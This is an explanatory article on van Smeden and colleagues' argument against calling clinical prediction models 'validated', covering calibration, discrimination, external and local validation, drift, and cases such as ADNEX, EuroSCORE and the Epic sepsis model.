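# Maarten van Smeden's view that no prediction model is ever simply "validated"

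## What did van Smeden and his coauthors claim about validated prediction models?

Maarten van Smeden is a medical statistician at UMC Utrecht, a university hospital in the Netherlands, where he heads the methodology research programme of the Julius Center for Health Sciences and Primary Care. His staff profile, UMC Utrecht's *Maarten van Smeden*, gives his main interest as methods for developing, validating and implementing prediction models. Early in the covid-19 pandemic he was last author of a review of the models that researchers were quickly publishing. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, rated all 66 models they found at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none of them for use. In 2023 van Smeden and three colleagues made a more general complaint about the word "validated".

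A clinical prediction model is an algorithm, such as a short regression formula or a neural network, that uses a patient's characteristics to estimate their risk of having or developing a condition. ADNEX, for instance, estimates before surgery how likely a woman's ovarian tumour is to be malignant, and surgeons can use the estimate to choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that there are more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 300 for cardiovascular disease, but that clinicians routinely use very few.

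### Good ranking, wrong risks

A model can put patients in the right order and still get every risk wrong. Take ten invented patients and a model that doubles each one's true risk:

| Patient | Model's estimate | True risk | Has the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% | yes |
| B | 80% | 40% | no |
| C | 60% | 30% | yes |
| D | 50% | 25% | no |
| E | 40% | 20% | no |
| F | 30% | 15% | no |
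| G | 20% | 10% | no |
| H | 10% | 5% | no |
| I | 10% | 5% | no |
| J | 10% | 5% | no |

Discrimination is how well a model gives higher risk estimates to patients who have the outcome than to those who do not. The usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes is the c-statistic, also known as the AUC or AUROC. It is the share of pairs, each with one patient who has the condition and one who does not, in which the patient with the condition has the higher estimate. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Two patients here have the condition and eight do not, which makes 16 pairs. Patient A has a higher estimate than all eight, and Patient C has a higher estimate than all of them except B. The model therefore ranks 15 of the 16 pairs correctly, which gives a c-statistic of 0.94.

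Calibration is how closely the estimated risks match the proportion of patients who have the outcome, and on this the model does badly. Its ten estimates add up to 4, so it expected four cases, and there were two. Dividing observed events by expected events gives an O:E ratio of 0.5; below 1 means that the model overestimated risk. Now suppose that doctors treat everyone whose risk is 30% or more. With this model they treat six people, A to F. With the true risks they would treat three. Halving every estimate cures the problem and leaves the c-statistic at exactly 0.94, because the order of the patients stays the same. (Ten patients are of course far too few for a real test, where a common rule of thumb asks for at least 100 to 200 in the smaller outcome group.)

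*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a guidance paper that van Smeden coauthored, takes the same point to an extreme. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would be advised against the extensive operation.

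Models in actual use have had a milder form of the same fault. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, with van Smeden as third author, called calibration the "Achilles heel" of predictive analytics and complained that researchers check it far less often than discrimination. Their main example compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, using an external study of two million British patients. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771, so Framingham ranked patients slightly better, and someone choosing by AUC alone would have picked it. But Framingham overestimated risk and QRISK2 did not. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, almost twice the 110 that QRISK2 would select.

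Patients also make plans based on these numbers. In 2019, van Smeden and his coauthors gave the example of a model that predicts whether in vitro fertilisation will lead to a live birth. If it overestimates the chances, it gives false hope to couples who are already under strain, however well it ranks them by their chances.

Besides being wrong on average, a model's risk estimates can be too extreme, which means too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. Statisticians measure this with the calibration slope, which should be 1 and falls below 1 when the estimates are too extreme. One model for obstructive coronary artery disease was built on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres. When researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its risk estimates were too high on average and its calibration slope was 0.63. Re-estimating the model's coefficients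 improved the calibration.

### Which patients to test on

The Innsbruck study was an external validation, which tests a finished model on new patients from another place or a later period. Internal validation tests the model on the patient population it was developed from. Researchers do both because a model tends to perform better on the data used to develop it than on new data. When there are many predictors and few patients, the model fits chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones, which is called overfitting.

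Collins and colleagues show how large the effect can be, using data from CRASH-2, a trial with 20,207 participants. They built models to predict death within 28 days from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten variables that were pure noise. The model fitted to all participants had a c-statistic of 0.815. They then refitted it 500 times on samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients and tested each version on the same sample used to fit it. In the small samples, the c-statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, and its average was well above the model's true performance.

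Internal validation is meant to correct the overly high score a model gets on the patients used to build it. In bootstrapping, for example, the researcher draws a new sample from the original patients, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. The researcher rebuilds the model on that sample and measures how much better it does there than on the original data. After several hundred rounds, the researcher subtracts the average gap, which estimates the optimism, from the original model's score. Cross-validation reaches a similar result by leaving out one group of patients at a time, building the model on the rest, and testing it on the group left out.

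Neither method uses data on patients from anywhere else. A researcher can use them to check whether the model would do as well on more patients of the same kind. Only external validation provides evidence about transportability, which is whether the model would do as well in another hospital, or in the same hospital five years later.

### The snapshot argument

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) call a single successful external validation "only a snapshot" of one patient population in one place and period. It can be informative about the model's performance there, but it cannot support a claim about performance elsewhere, because patients and the ways of measuring them differ between places and change over time. The authors conclude that nobody can definitively claim that a model is "externally valid", and that researchers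 should avoid the term.

Van Smeden and his coauthors make two claims, which are not equally strong. The first is that a good result in Innsbruck shows only how well a model performs there, which is hard to dispute. The second is that no model should be called "validated", not even an imagined one with good, consistent results in tens of locations, since the next location could still differ.

The word "validated" can mislead readers even when it is meant only as shorthand for "somebody tested this and it did all right". In guidance published in the BMJ in 2024, Collins and colleagues, including van Smeden, call the term "validation" ill defined and say that researchers use it inconsistently. It suggests that the model has met some agreed standard, and a reader may wrongly take it as approval for use in the clinic. Yet many models do poorly in the study that is supposed to have validated them.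 Collins and colleagues therefore describe calling a model validated just because someone has run a validation study as "unhelpful and arguably misleading".

Van Smeden is the corresponding author of the 2023 paper, but all four authors hold the view. Van Calster wrote the draft, and all four helped to conceive, review and edit the paper. They published it in BMC Medicine as an opinion article, and it contains no new study. The examples come from published work, apart from some ovarian tumour data that the authors reused to compare centres. Because they chose the examples to illustrate an argument, the examples establish that performance can vary a great deal, but they don't establish how often it varies enough to change what happens to patients.

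Van Smeden and his coauthors support validation, despite the paper's title. They want researchers to develop fewer new models and put the effort into larger and better validation studies of the promising ones. They accept that if the calibration curve, which plots observed proportions against estimated risks, lies close to the ideal diagonal and has a narrow confidence interval, one may conclude that the risk estimates were appropriate, at least in the setting of that study. But they object to going on to call the model valid.

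Van Smeden had made the point in a 2022 lecture, where he compared prediction models to cars, which need crash tests, regular inspection and maintenance. The comparison fits the paper well, because a crash test is useful even though the car will need later inspections, and passing it doesn't make those inspections unnecessary. He has since put even more emphasis on validation. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025), which he coauthored, argues that trust in models whose workings nobody can explain should rest on rigorous validation and on studies of their effect on medical decisions, rather than on software that claims to explain them.

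Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) give a related warning in *From bedside to bench*. They write that reaching some arbitrary level of statistical performance does not guarantee that a predictive tool will make a difference in practice, and they cite an estimate of 10,000 new models a year. Van Smeden is not an author of that paper, but Van Calster and Wynants, two of his coauthors on the 2023 paper, are.

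### The habits they want to end

In 2023, van Smeden and his coauthors also criticised the practice of declaring a model validated when its c-statistic in new patients exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, writing that such criteria "lack scientific underpinning". The model with the ten invented patients exceeds both thresholds even though it doubles everyone's estimated risk. The c-statistic also ignores the consequences of mistakes. Missing a malignant tumour is usually much worse than operating too extensively on a benign one, and how much worse depends on the decision being made. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues, in their 2024 guidance on performance measures, hold that no AUROC value marks the point at which a model becomes useful. The c-statistic also depends on which patients are included, since patients who closely resemble one another are harder to rank.

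Another habit is to call a model validated if the 95% confidence interval of the new c-statistic includes the value that the developers originally reported. Van Smeden and his coauthors reach the same verdict on this habit, but don't explain what is wrong with it. One defect is that the rule favours small studies, because their wide intervals are more likely to include the original value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developers reported 0.80. A study of a hundred or so patients finds 0.70, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.82, so the model passes. A study of many thousands finds 0.78, with an interval from 0.77 to 0.79, so the model fails, although it performed better and the evidence is far stronger. The rule also ignores calibration, as the pass mark does.

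Finally, although the 2023 authors want more validation, they oppose some journals' refusal to publish a new model without an external validation. They worry that this rule invites selective reporting, because a team that needs one external result to get published has an incentive to show a setting in which the model did well. Collins and colleagues are harsher and call the journals' stance "outdated and misinformed". They think it encourages studies that are too small, use whatever patients are at hand, or split a single dataset in two and present one half as external.

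The rule also leaves less data for developing the model, because researchers hold back some patients for the test. Collins and colleagues would rather have developers use all their data, carry out a sound internal validation, and leave external validation to later studies, each aimed at a particular target population. They think an immediate external validation may not be necessary if the original data are large and representative of the patients for whom the model is intended.

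This is persuasive as a criticism of the rule, but less so as a plan for replacing it. Collins and colleagues say that external validation studies are scarce, that journals show little interest in them, and that mostly the favourable ones get published. If editors dropped the requirement and changed nothing else, some models would lose a poor external test without getting a better one.

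## Why does the same model perform differently in another hospital or year?

In 2023, Van Calster and colleagues gave three reasons to expect a model's performance to vary: patients differ between places, measurement methods differ between places, and both change over time. Real data usually mix the three, so invented numbers are useful for seeing how each one works.

### Patients differ

A model can give every patient the correct risk and still have a lower c-statistic in one hospital than in another. Suppose hospital X has 200 patients, half with a true risk of 10% and half with a true risk of 50%. Sixty turn out to have the condition, 10 from the low-risk half and 50 from the high-risk half. The model's c-statistic is 0.74 if ties count as half a correct pair. Hospital Y also has 200 patients, 60 of them with the condition, but half have a true risk of 25% and half 35%. The model's risks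 are again all correct, but its c-statistic is only 0.56, because the patients' risks are so similar that they barely separate those with the condition from those without it.

Calibration goes wrong for another reason, which is that the model leaves out some of what affects risk. If it included everything, its estimates would be correctly higher in a hospital with older or sicker patients. But a doctor may send a woman to a cancer centre because of something that is not among the model's predictors. Two women of the same age with the same scan measurements can then have different risks of cancer, depending on which hospital they are in.

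In *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* (2020), Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues tested two versions of ADNEX and four other models on 4,905 women at 17 centres in seven countries. At the oncology centres 26% of the women had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. The highest and lowest proportions were both in Milan, where 161 of 367 women had a malignant tumour at one oncology centre and 1 of 91 did at another hospital. The models' c-statistics ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at oncology centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

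Calibration varied between centres for every model, even though all the examiners followed one protocol and ADNEX accounts for the type of centre. All the models also overestimated risk in women whose doctors monitored the tumour instead of operating at once, because the developers had used data only from women who had surgery. Still, ADNEX had an overall c-statistic of 0.94 and was reasonably well calibrated on average, so a model can be good even if its performance varies between hospitals.

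The differences were much larger in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (2022), in which de Jong, Rousset and colleagues, including van Smeden, tested eight models on about 47,000 hospital patients in 18 countries. One, the Wang clinical model from Wuhan, predicts death in hospital from age, history of hypertension and history of heart disease. Across 24 groups of patients, each from one hospital, cohort or country, its pooled ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.65, so about a third fewer patients died than it predicted.

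The 95% confidence interval around that average was 0.52 to 0.82. A hospital considering the model needs the prediction interval, the range in which performance in a new setting should fall. That interval was 0.23 to 1.89, so deaths at the next hospital might be anywhere from less than a quarter to nearly twice the number predicted.

The death rates make this variation in performance less surprising. Patients at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden had a mean age of 57 and 12% died, while those in the Mexican national data had a mean age of 59 and 46% died. A model that uses only age and two chronic conditions can hardly account for that gap, because it has no information on how ill people were on arrival or what care they received. Treatment also changed during the study, which ran from November 2019 to April 2021, so time is part of the explanation.

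The Wang team had not published the model's intercept, the number that sets the overall level of risk, so de Jong and colleagues had to reconstruct it from a chart. An error there would push the ratios in all 24 groups in the same direction, which might explain part of the low average but not the wide spread.

An average can also hide the problem completely. The Xie model, another of the eight, had a pooled O:E ratio of 0.96, which looks almost perfect, but its prediction interval ran from 0.21 to 4.28.

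Newer methods have the same problem. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) describes a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioactive iodine. At a second centre, the model's c-statistic was close to 0.90, but its O:E ratio was 0.61 and its calibration slope was 0.30, so its risk estimates were too high on average and far too extreme.

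### How much of a fall in the c-statistic comes from patient mix?

In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (2022), Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues ran 158 external validations of 104 models, using patients from clinical trials. The median c-statistic was 0.76 in the developers' data and 0.64 in the trials. The researchers also calculated what each model's c-statistic would have been in the trial patients if its risk estimates had been correct. That value depends only on how widely the estimates are spread, as in hospitals X and Y, and its median was 0.68.

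The drop from 0.76 to 0.68 reflects patient mix, because even a perfectly correct model would have lost that much. The further drop to 0.64 reflects errors in the models. On these medians, patient mix explains two thirds of the total drop (0.08 of 0.12).

In their 2023 paper, Van Calster and colleagues cited the same three medians but put the share due to patient mix at about one third. They treated 0.68 as the trial result after adjustment for patient characteristics, so they attributed the difference between 0.64 and 0.68 to patient mix. The original study defines that difference as model error. About one third is therefore the share due to model error, which the 2023 paper misattributed to patient mix even though two of its authors, Van Calster and Steyerberg, had also worked on the original study.

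Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the fall to patient mix. Subtracting the medians can give a different share, because the developers' c-statistic was available for only 111 of the 158 validations, and a difference between medians can differ from the typical difference within each validation. A fair reading of their results is that patient mix explains half to two thirds of the fall, not one third. The share also depends on the disease. For acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and related emergencies, the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and correct models would have reached only 0.71, so patient mix explains nearly all of the fall.

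This correction strengthens the first of the three reasons. It also means that a lower c-statistic in a new hospital is often not due to a flaw in the model. But clinical trials tend to recruit unusually similar patients, so patient mix probably explains less of the difference between two ordinary hospitals.

The same study gives some idea of how often the errors matter for treatment. For 132 of the validations, the researchers weighed the patients a model would rightly select for treatment against those it would select needlessly, and compared the result with treating everyone or no one. In 120 of them (91%), using the model was worse than the better of those two policies at some treatment threshold between half and twice the average risk. At a threshold equal to the average risk, it was worse in only 10.

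The researchers acknowledge that the 91% may overstate the problem, because it counts models that would do well at the thresholds doctors actually use. Adjusting each model's average predicted risk to match the trial patients removed all the harm at the average-risk threshold, but 73% of the models still did harm at some threshold in the range.

### Measurements differ

A model's weights suit the measurements that its developers used. Luijken, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2020) isolated this effect in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models* by keeping the patients the same and changing only how one predictor was measured. In each of nine scenarios, they built a model with one version of the measurement, tested it with the other, and then swapped the two. The data covered ovarian tumours, early pregnancy and Lynch syndrome, an inherited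 condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer.

One scenario imitated a simple mistake in using an ovarian tumour model. The model's developers had counted any solid part of a tumour larger than 50 mm in diameter as 50 mm. When the researchers entered the full diameters instead, the model overestimated risk and its calibration slope fell to 0.71. Its c-statistic fell by less than 0.01, and it changed by less than 0.01 in every other ovarian and Lynch scenario too, so anyone checking only how well the models ranked patients by risk would have missed the problem.

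Even a better measurement can make the risk estimates worse. In hospital X, 100 patients have a risk of 10% and 100 have a risk of 50%. Suppose the developers could separate the two groups only with a crude test that misclassifies a quarter of each. Of the 100 patients who test positive, 75 have a risk of 50% and 25 have a risk of 10%, so 40 of them have the condition. Of the 100 who test negative, 20 have it. The model therefore gives a risk of 40% to patients who test positive and 20% to those who test negative, and these estimates are right as long as the hospital uses the crude test.

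Then the hospital buys a perfect test. The c-statistic rises from 0.62 to 0.74, but patients who test positive have a predicted risk of 40% and a true risk of 50%, while those who test negative have a predicted risk of 20% and a true risk of 10%. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk of at least 45%, they will treat nobody, although half of the patients have a true risk above that threshold.

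Luijken and colleagues found something similar with hCG, a pregnancy hormone. They built a model on levels in urine and tested it on levels in blood, which predict better. The c-statistic rose by about 0.08, but the estimated chances of an ongoing pregnancy in the womb were too low on average. The calibration slope was 1.67, which suggests that the estimates were also too close together. But this example had only 75 patients, and the interval for the slope (0.83 to 3.47) includes the ideal value of 1. The blood readings were also lower than the urine readings, which could alone have lowered the estimates.

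Clinicians' records can vary as much as laboratory tests. Van Calster and colleagues describe an analysis, led by Wynants, of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours examined by 40 clinicians. The share of women recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% across clinicians. Some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Clinicians can also disagree about the outcome. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays, all seven agreed on only 52.

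A model trained on medical images may base its predictions partly on how the images were taken. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. Its c-statistic was 0.78 on other X-rays from the same system. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers then matched each X-ray that showed a fracture with one from a similar patient that did not. When they matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the c-statistic dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital variables, such as the scanner model and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, it dropped to 0.52, which is no better than chance.

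The network had learned who tends to have a fracture and how the hospital handles such patients, instead of what a broken hip looks like. From the X-ray alone, the researchers could identify the scanner model almost perfectly. The hospital variables alone predicted fracture with a c-statistic of 0.89, better than the image did. Such a shortcut works only while the same kinds of patients go to the same scanners. The researchers didn't test this network at another hospital, but there is no reason to expect its shortcuts to work there.

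Matching makes patients more alike, which lowers the c-statistic of even a sound model, so the drop to 0.67 alone would be weak evidence that the network relied on shortcuts. But a network that recognised fractures should still have beaten chance after full matching. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same check on a network from Adelaide, and its c-statistic was 0.99 before and after matching. Its developers had trained it on about twice as many X-rays, with a higher proportion of fractures, and had used much higher-resolution images cropped to the hip joint. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the check was less strict, but the result suggests that image models need not depend on shortcuts.

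### Time passes

EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Its developers built it in 1999 from 14,781 patients at 128 European centres, according to the review *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* (2026). Hickey and colleagues later followed its performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| | Start of study (2001) | End of study (2011) |
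|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Deaths predicted by EuroSCORE | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| O:E ratio from these figures | 0.73 | 0.37 |

EuroSCORE's predicted death rate rose because patients were getting older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, while the observed rate fell because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare were improving. The fall in deaths alone would have lowered the O:E ratio from 0.73 to 0.50, and the rise in predicted risk lowered it further to 0.37. (Hickey and colleagues give the starting ratio as 0.76, slightly above what the two percentages imply.) The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, because the patients at highest risk were still largely the same kinds of people.

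By the end, a hospital where 5% of patients died, well above the average of 2.8%, could still have appeared to do much better than EuroSCORE predicted.

A new version, EuroSCORE II, followed in 2012, based on 22,381 patients in 43 countries. It has not been accurate in every hospital either. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* (2026) covers a Latin American heart centre at an altitude of 2,600 metres. Among patients who had bypass surgery there, 6.1% died, while EuroSCORE II predicted 2.9%. An older points-based version of EuroSCORE came much closer, with an O:E ratio of 1.28, so a model that is out of date in Britain may be the better choice elsewhere.

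Statisticians call such changes in performance over time drift. Newer algorithms have not prevented it. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study by Davis and colleagues, who used logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and other methods to predict acute kidney injury. They built the models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The c-statistics stayed at around 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated risk as the injury fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%.

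Davis's models were built for research, but performance can also drift in a tool in everyday use. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied the Care Assessment Needs score, which the Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate the risk that a veteran will go into hospital or die within 90 days. The score covers more than five million people. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, 18.3% of those scored in 2016 went into hospital or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those scored in 2020. The researchers estimate that this change produced 18,288 additional false alarms.

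The score picked out the right people about as well in both years, with the top tenth including about 48% of all the veterans who went into hospital or died. But the share of veterans who did so fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If a tool always flags the same share of people and there are fewer cases to find, more of its alarms will be false. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years. Dividing the observed rates by this gives an O:E ratio of about 1.0 for 2016 and 0.8 for 2020. As with EuroSCORE, the model's ranking of patients held up better than its risk estimates.

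The yearly figures reported by Kolla and colleagues only partly fit their explanation, which links the drift mainly to the pandemic. About 18% of alarms were correct for the scores of December 2018, 16% for those of December 2019 and 14% for those of December 2020. The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached American hospitals, so more than half of the drop came too early for the pandemic to be the main cause. One possible cause is the use of the tool itself, which began in January 2019, because using a model can change the outcomes it predicts.

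The researchers found no significant drift in any measure between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Anyone who checked the tool in spring 2019, soon after it went into use, would have seen three years of steady results and no sign of the fall that began with the next year's scores.

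## Can enough testing settle whether a model works, and what should hospitals do?

In *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (2024), van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues examined whether enough tests elsewhere make a model's next result predictable. They used c-statistics from 1,603 external validations of 469 cardiovascular models in a public registry to estimate how much a model's true c-statistic differs between settings. Steyerberg also co-wrote the 2023 paper, so this was not an independent test, but it draws on hundreds of models rather than a handful of chosen examples.

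### What more studies cannot remove

The results of validation studies differ partly by chance, because each study has a limited number of patients. They also differ because of heterogeneity, the real variation between settings. Van Leeuwen and colleagues express heterogeneity as a standard deviation, τ, and the 95% prediction interval for the next setting is then:

average c-statistic ± 1.96 × √(s² + τ²)

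Here s is the standard error of the average, which shrinks towards zero as studies are added. Adding studies doesn't reduce τ, because it doesn't make hospitals more alike. The researchers put τ at about 0.05 for a typical model (their mean estimate was 0.055), and 1.96 × 0.05 is 0.098. Even after a thousand studies, a model with an average c-statistic of 0.75 could therefore score anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.85 in the next hospital.

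The first test of a model can be badly misleading, as it was for the CRUSADE score, which estimates the risk of major bleeding after a certain type of heart attack. A year after the score was published, a Spanish team found a c-statistic of 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87. After eight more validations, the average was 0.69, with an interval of 0.63 to 0.76, entirely below the first. The prediction interval for a new validation ran from 0.5, no better than chance, to 0.89, which is very good. CRUSADE's performance varied more than is typical, with a standard deviation between validations (τ) of 0.09, well above the usual value.

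Someone with only the Spanish result could still have made a more realistic forecast. Its standard error was about 0.026, and putting that and a τ of 0.055 into the formula gives a range of 0.70 to 0.94 for the next hospital. This range is more than twice as wide as the published interval but still narrowly excludes the later average. The researchers' preferred method also pulls a single result towards 0.73, the average for all the cardiovascular models, because a very good first result is often partly luck.

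Such forecasts matter because most models have had few tests. Of the 469 models, 239 had one external validation and only 69 had five or more. Nobody can estimate τ from one study, so the usual software sets it to zero and makes the interval far too narrow. The published version, *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), specifies that this problem arises when a model has fewer than five validations.

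These results cover only one specialty, and the models date from 1990 to early 2015. Without data on individual patients, van Leeuwen and colleagues could not separate the effect of patient mix from errors in the models. The part of the ±0.1 that comes from patient mix would remain even if every risk estimate were correct. More studies elsewhere would not reduce the uncertainty, which they call "irreducible", but a hospital could narrow the forecast by using what it knows about its own patients. The study also has no calibration data. Since calibration usually varies more than discrimination, the uncertainty about the risk estimates is probably greater.

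### What to test before using a model

In 2023, Van Calster and colleagues gave advice for each stage. Developers should collect data from several sites, define predictors the same way at each one, and cross-validate the model by leaving out one site at a time. They can also include the type of hospital as a predictor, as ADNEX does. Researchers who test a finished model should use several sites too. Before using the model, a hospital should run a local validation, which tests it on the hospital's own patients. After that, Van Calster and colleagues ask hospitals only to "consider" monitoring performance and updating the model, especially when calibration is poor.

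A hospital first has to find a model worth testing. In *Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models* (2026), Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, with van Smeden as last author, propose five questions for a first appraisal of models in medical journals. They blame the limited use of such models on poor reporting, limited generalisability beyond the original patients, and a lack of easy-to-use software. A hospital can reject many candidates on these grounds without any data of its own. For example, it cannot test a model if the developers have published neither the whole model nor a working program.

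For the local test itself, the best guide is Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models to support medical decisions*, the final version of the guidance that van Smeden coauthored. Of 32 measures, they consider these essential:

- the c-statistic
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit
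- a plot of the estimated risks of patients with and without the condition

Net benefit measures whether decisions made with the model are better than treating everyone or no one, which is what hospitals care about most. Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate it with ADNEX and the 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. If surgeons operate extensively whenever the estimated risk is at least 10%, they implicitly accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations to treat one cancer properly.

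Operating extensively on everyone would catch all 434 cancers but put 460 women with benign tumours through the bigger operation. With ADNEX, the surgeons would spare 296 of those women and miss 20 cancers. If missing one cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary extensive operations, sparing 296 women makes up for about 33 missed cancers. Using the model is therefore better by the equivalent of about 13 cancers per 894 women. Its net benefit is 0.44, against 0.43 for operating extensively on everyone.

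ADNEX beat both default policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range that clinicians considered reasonable, even though it underestimated risk, with an O:E ratio of 1.23. So a hospital need not reject a model because its calibration plot is imperfect. It can often update the model with two numbers, one that shifts all the risks up or down and one that spreads them out or draws them together. Such an update improved ADNEX's calibration and left its c-statistic unchanged. Classification accuracy and the F1 score, two popular measures, got worse after the update, which is one reason the guidance warns against relying on them.

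### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health records to American hospitals, along with prediction models that run inside the records. In 2018 it released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported a c-statistic between 0.76 and 0.83 from tests at three sites.

Independent results were much worse. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three studies with 922,754 patients and found an average c-statistic of 0.65. In one of those studies, the c-statistic ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, all below Epic's range. At the University of Michigan, it was 0.63. With the alert threshold used there, the model caught a third of sepsis cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false.

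Another Epic model did better in outside tests. The deterioration index, which warns that a patient may need intensive care or die, averaged 0.79 in those tests and 0.80 in Epic's own. A hospital could not have known from Epic's figures alone which of the two models would perform as well in outside tests.

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each tuned it this way. Its c-statistic ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the old version at every site. Local tuning may explain some of the improvement, but Epic had also switched to a different type of algorithm and fixed other problems, so we can't tell from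 this study how much.

Even the tuned model varied a great deal between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. The model also gave about three to seven false alerts for every correct one, depending on the site. These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Those patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

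By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

### Is external validation still worth doing?

Experts who agree that one good test proves little disagree about how models should be tested. Van Smeden and his colleagues (2023) want more external validation, with a local test before use. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) would drop external validation as the standard and have each hospital test the model on its own patients, before use and regularly afterward.

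Under the plan proposed by Youssef and colleagues, a hospital first tries the model on past records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", recording its predictions without showing them to doctors, and compares them with what happens. It tunes the model on those data and keeps repeating the test after the model goes live. Youssef and colleagues point out that many models use information about how a hospital works as well as about its patients. They would be suspicious of a model for predicting readmissions that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

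Youssef and colleagues are right about the last step before use, but their plan gives a hospital no way to choose among hundreds of models. External studies can rule out the poor ones before every hospital spends months testing them. Youssef and colleagues also expect local validation to show whether a model is useful, but a silent test can't show that alone, because no doctor acts on the predictions. If a hospital tunes a model on its silent-mode data, it needs new patients to test the tuned model, or it will run into overfitting again.

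Van Smeden also coauthored a paper that sounds closer to Youssef's view. In *Don't be misled*, La Roi-Teeuw, van Royen and colleagues (2024) call external validation "often neither sufficient nor required" before a model goes into use. They still encourage it in general, and say that some models need several. Their position is compatible with the 2023 paper if the question is always which patients the model is for. A hospital that builds a model from its own recent patients, for its own use, may learn little from a test in another country. That reason for skipping external validation doesn't apply to a hospital that buys a model from a company.

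The dispute is also partly about terminology. Michigan's test of the Epic sepsis model was an external validation from Epic's point of view and a local one from Michigan's.

### Is the claim trivially true?

No test can guarantee how anything will perform next time. A blood pressure monitor that worked in ten hospitals might fail in the eleventh, yet people still accept that such a monitor can be validated.

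This objection succeeds against the 2023 paper's boldest claim. The paper denies the word "validated" even to a model that did well in tens of locations, because there is "no 100% guarantee" about the next one. Nothing in medicine meets that standard. A rule that denies the word to every model also doesn't distinguish ADNEX from CRUSADE.

The objection does not refute the more modest claim that one good result shows only how well a model performs in that setting. Unlike blood pressure, which means the same thing in every hospital, a model's c-statistic depends on who the patients are. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that it varies by ±0.1, which is substantial when half the models have had only one external test. A hospital would learn more from a prediction interval and a list of the places that tested the model than from the word "validated" or a ban on that word.

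### Hospitals with few patients

A rule of thumb for testing a model is to have 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. If 5% of patients have the outcome, that means testing the model on 2,000 to 4,000 patients. A hospital that sees 500 eligible patients a year would need four to eight years, and by then the model's performance may have drifted. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024), which van Smeden coauthored, gives a way to calculate the number for a particular study instead of using the rule of thumb.

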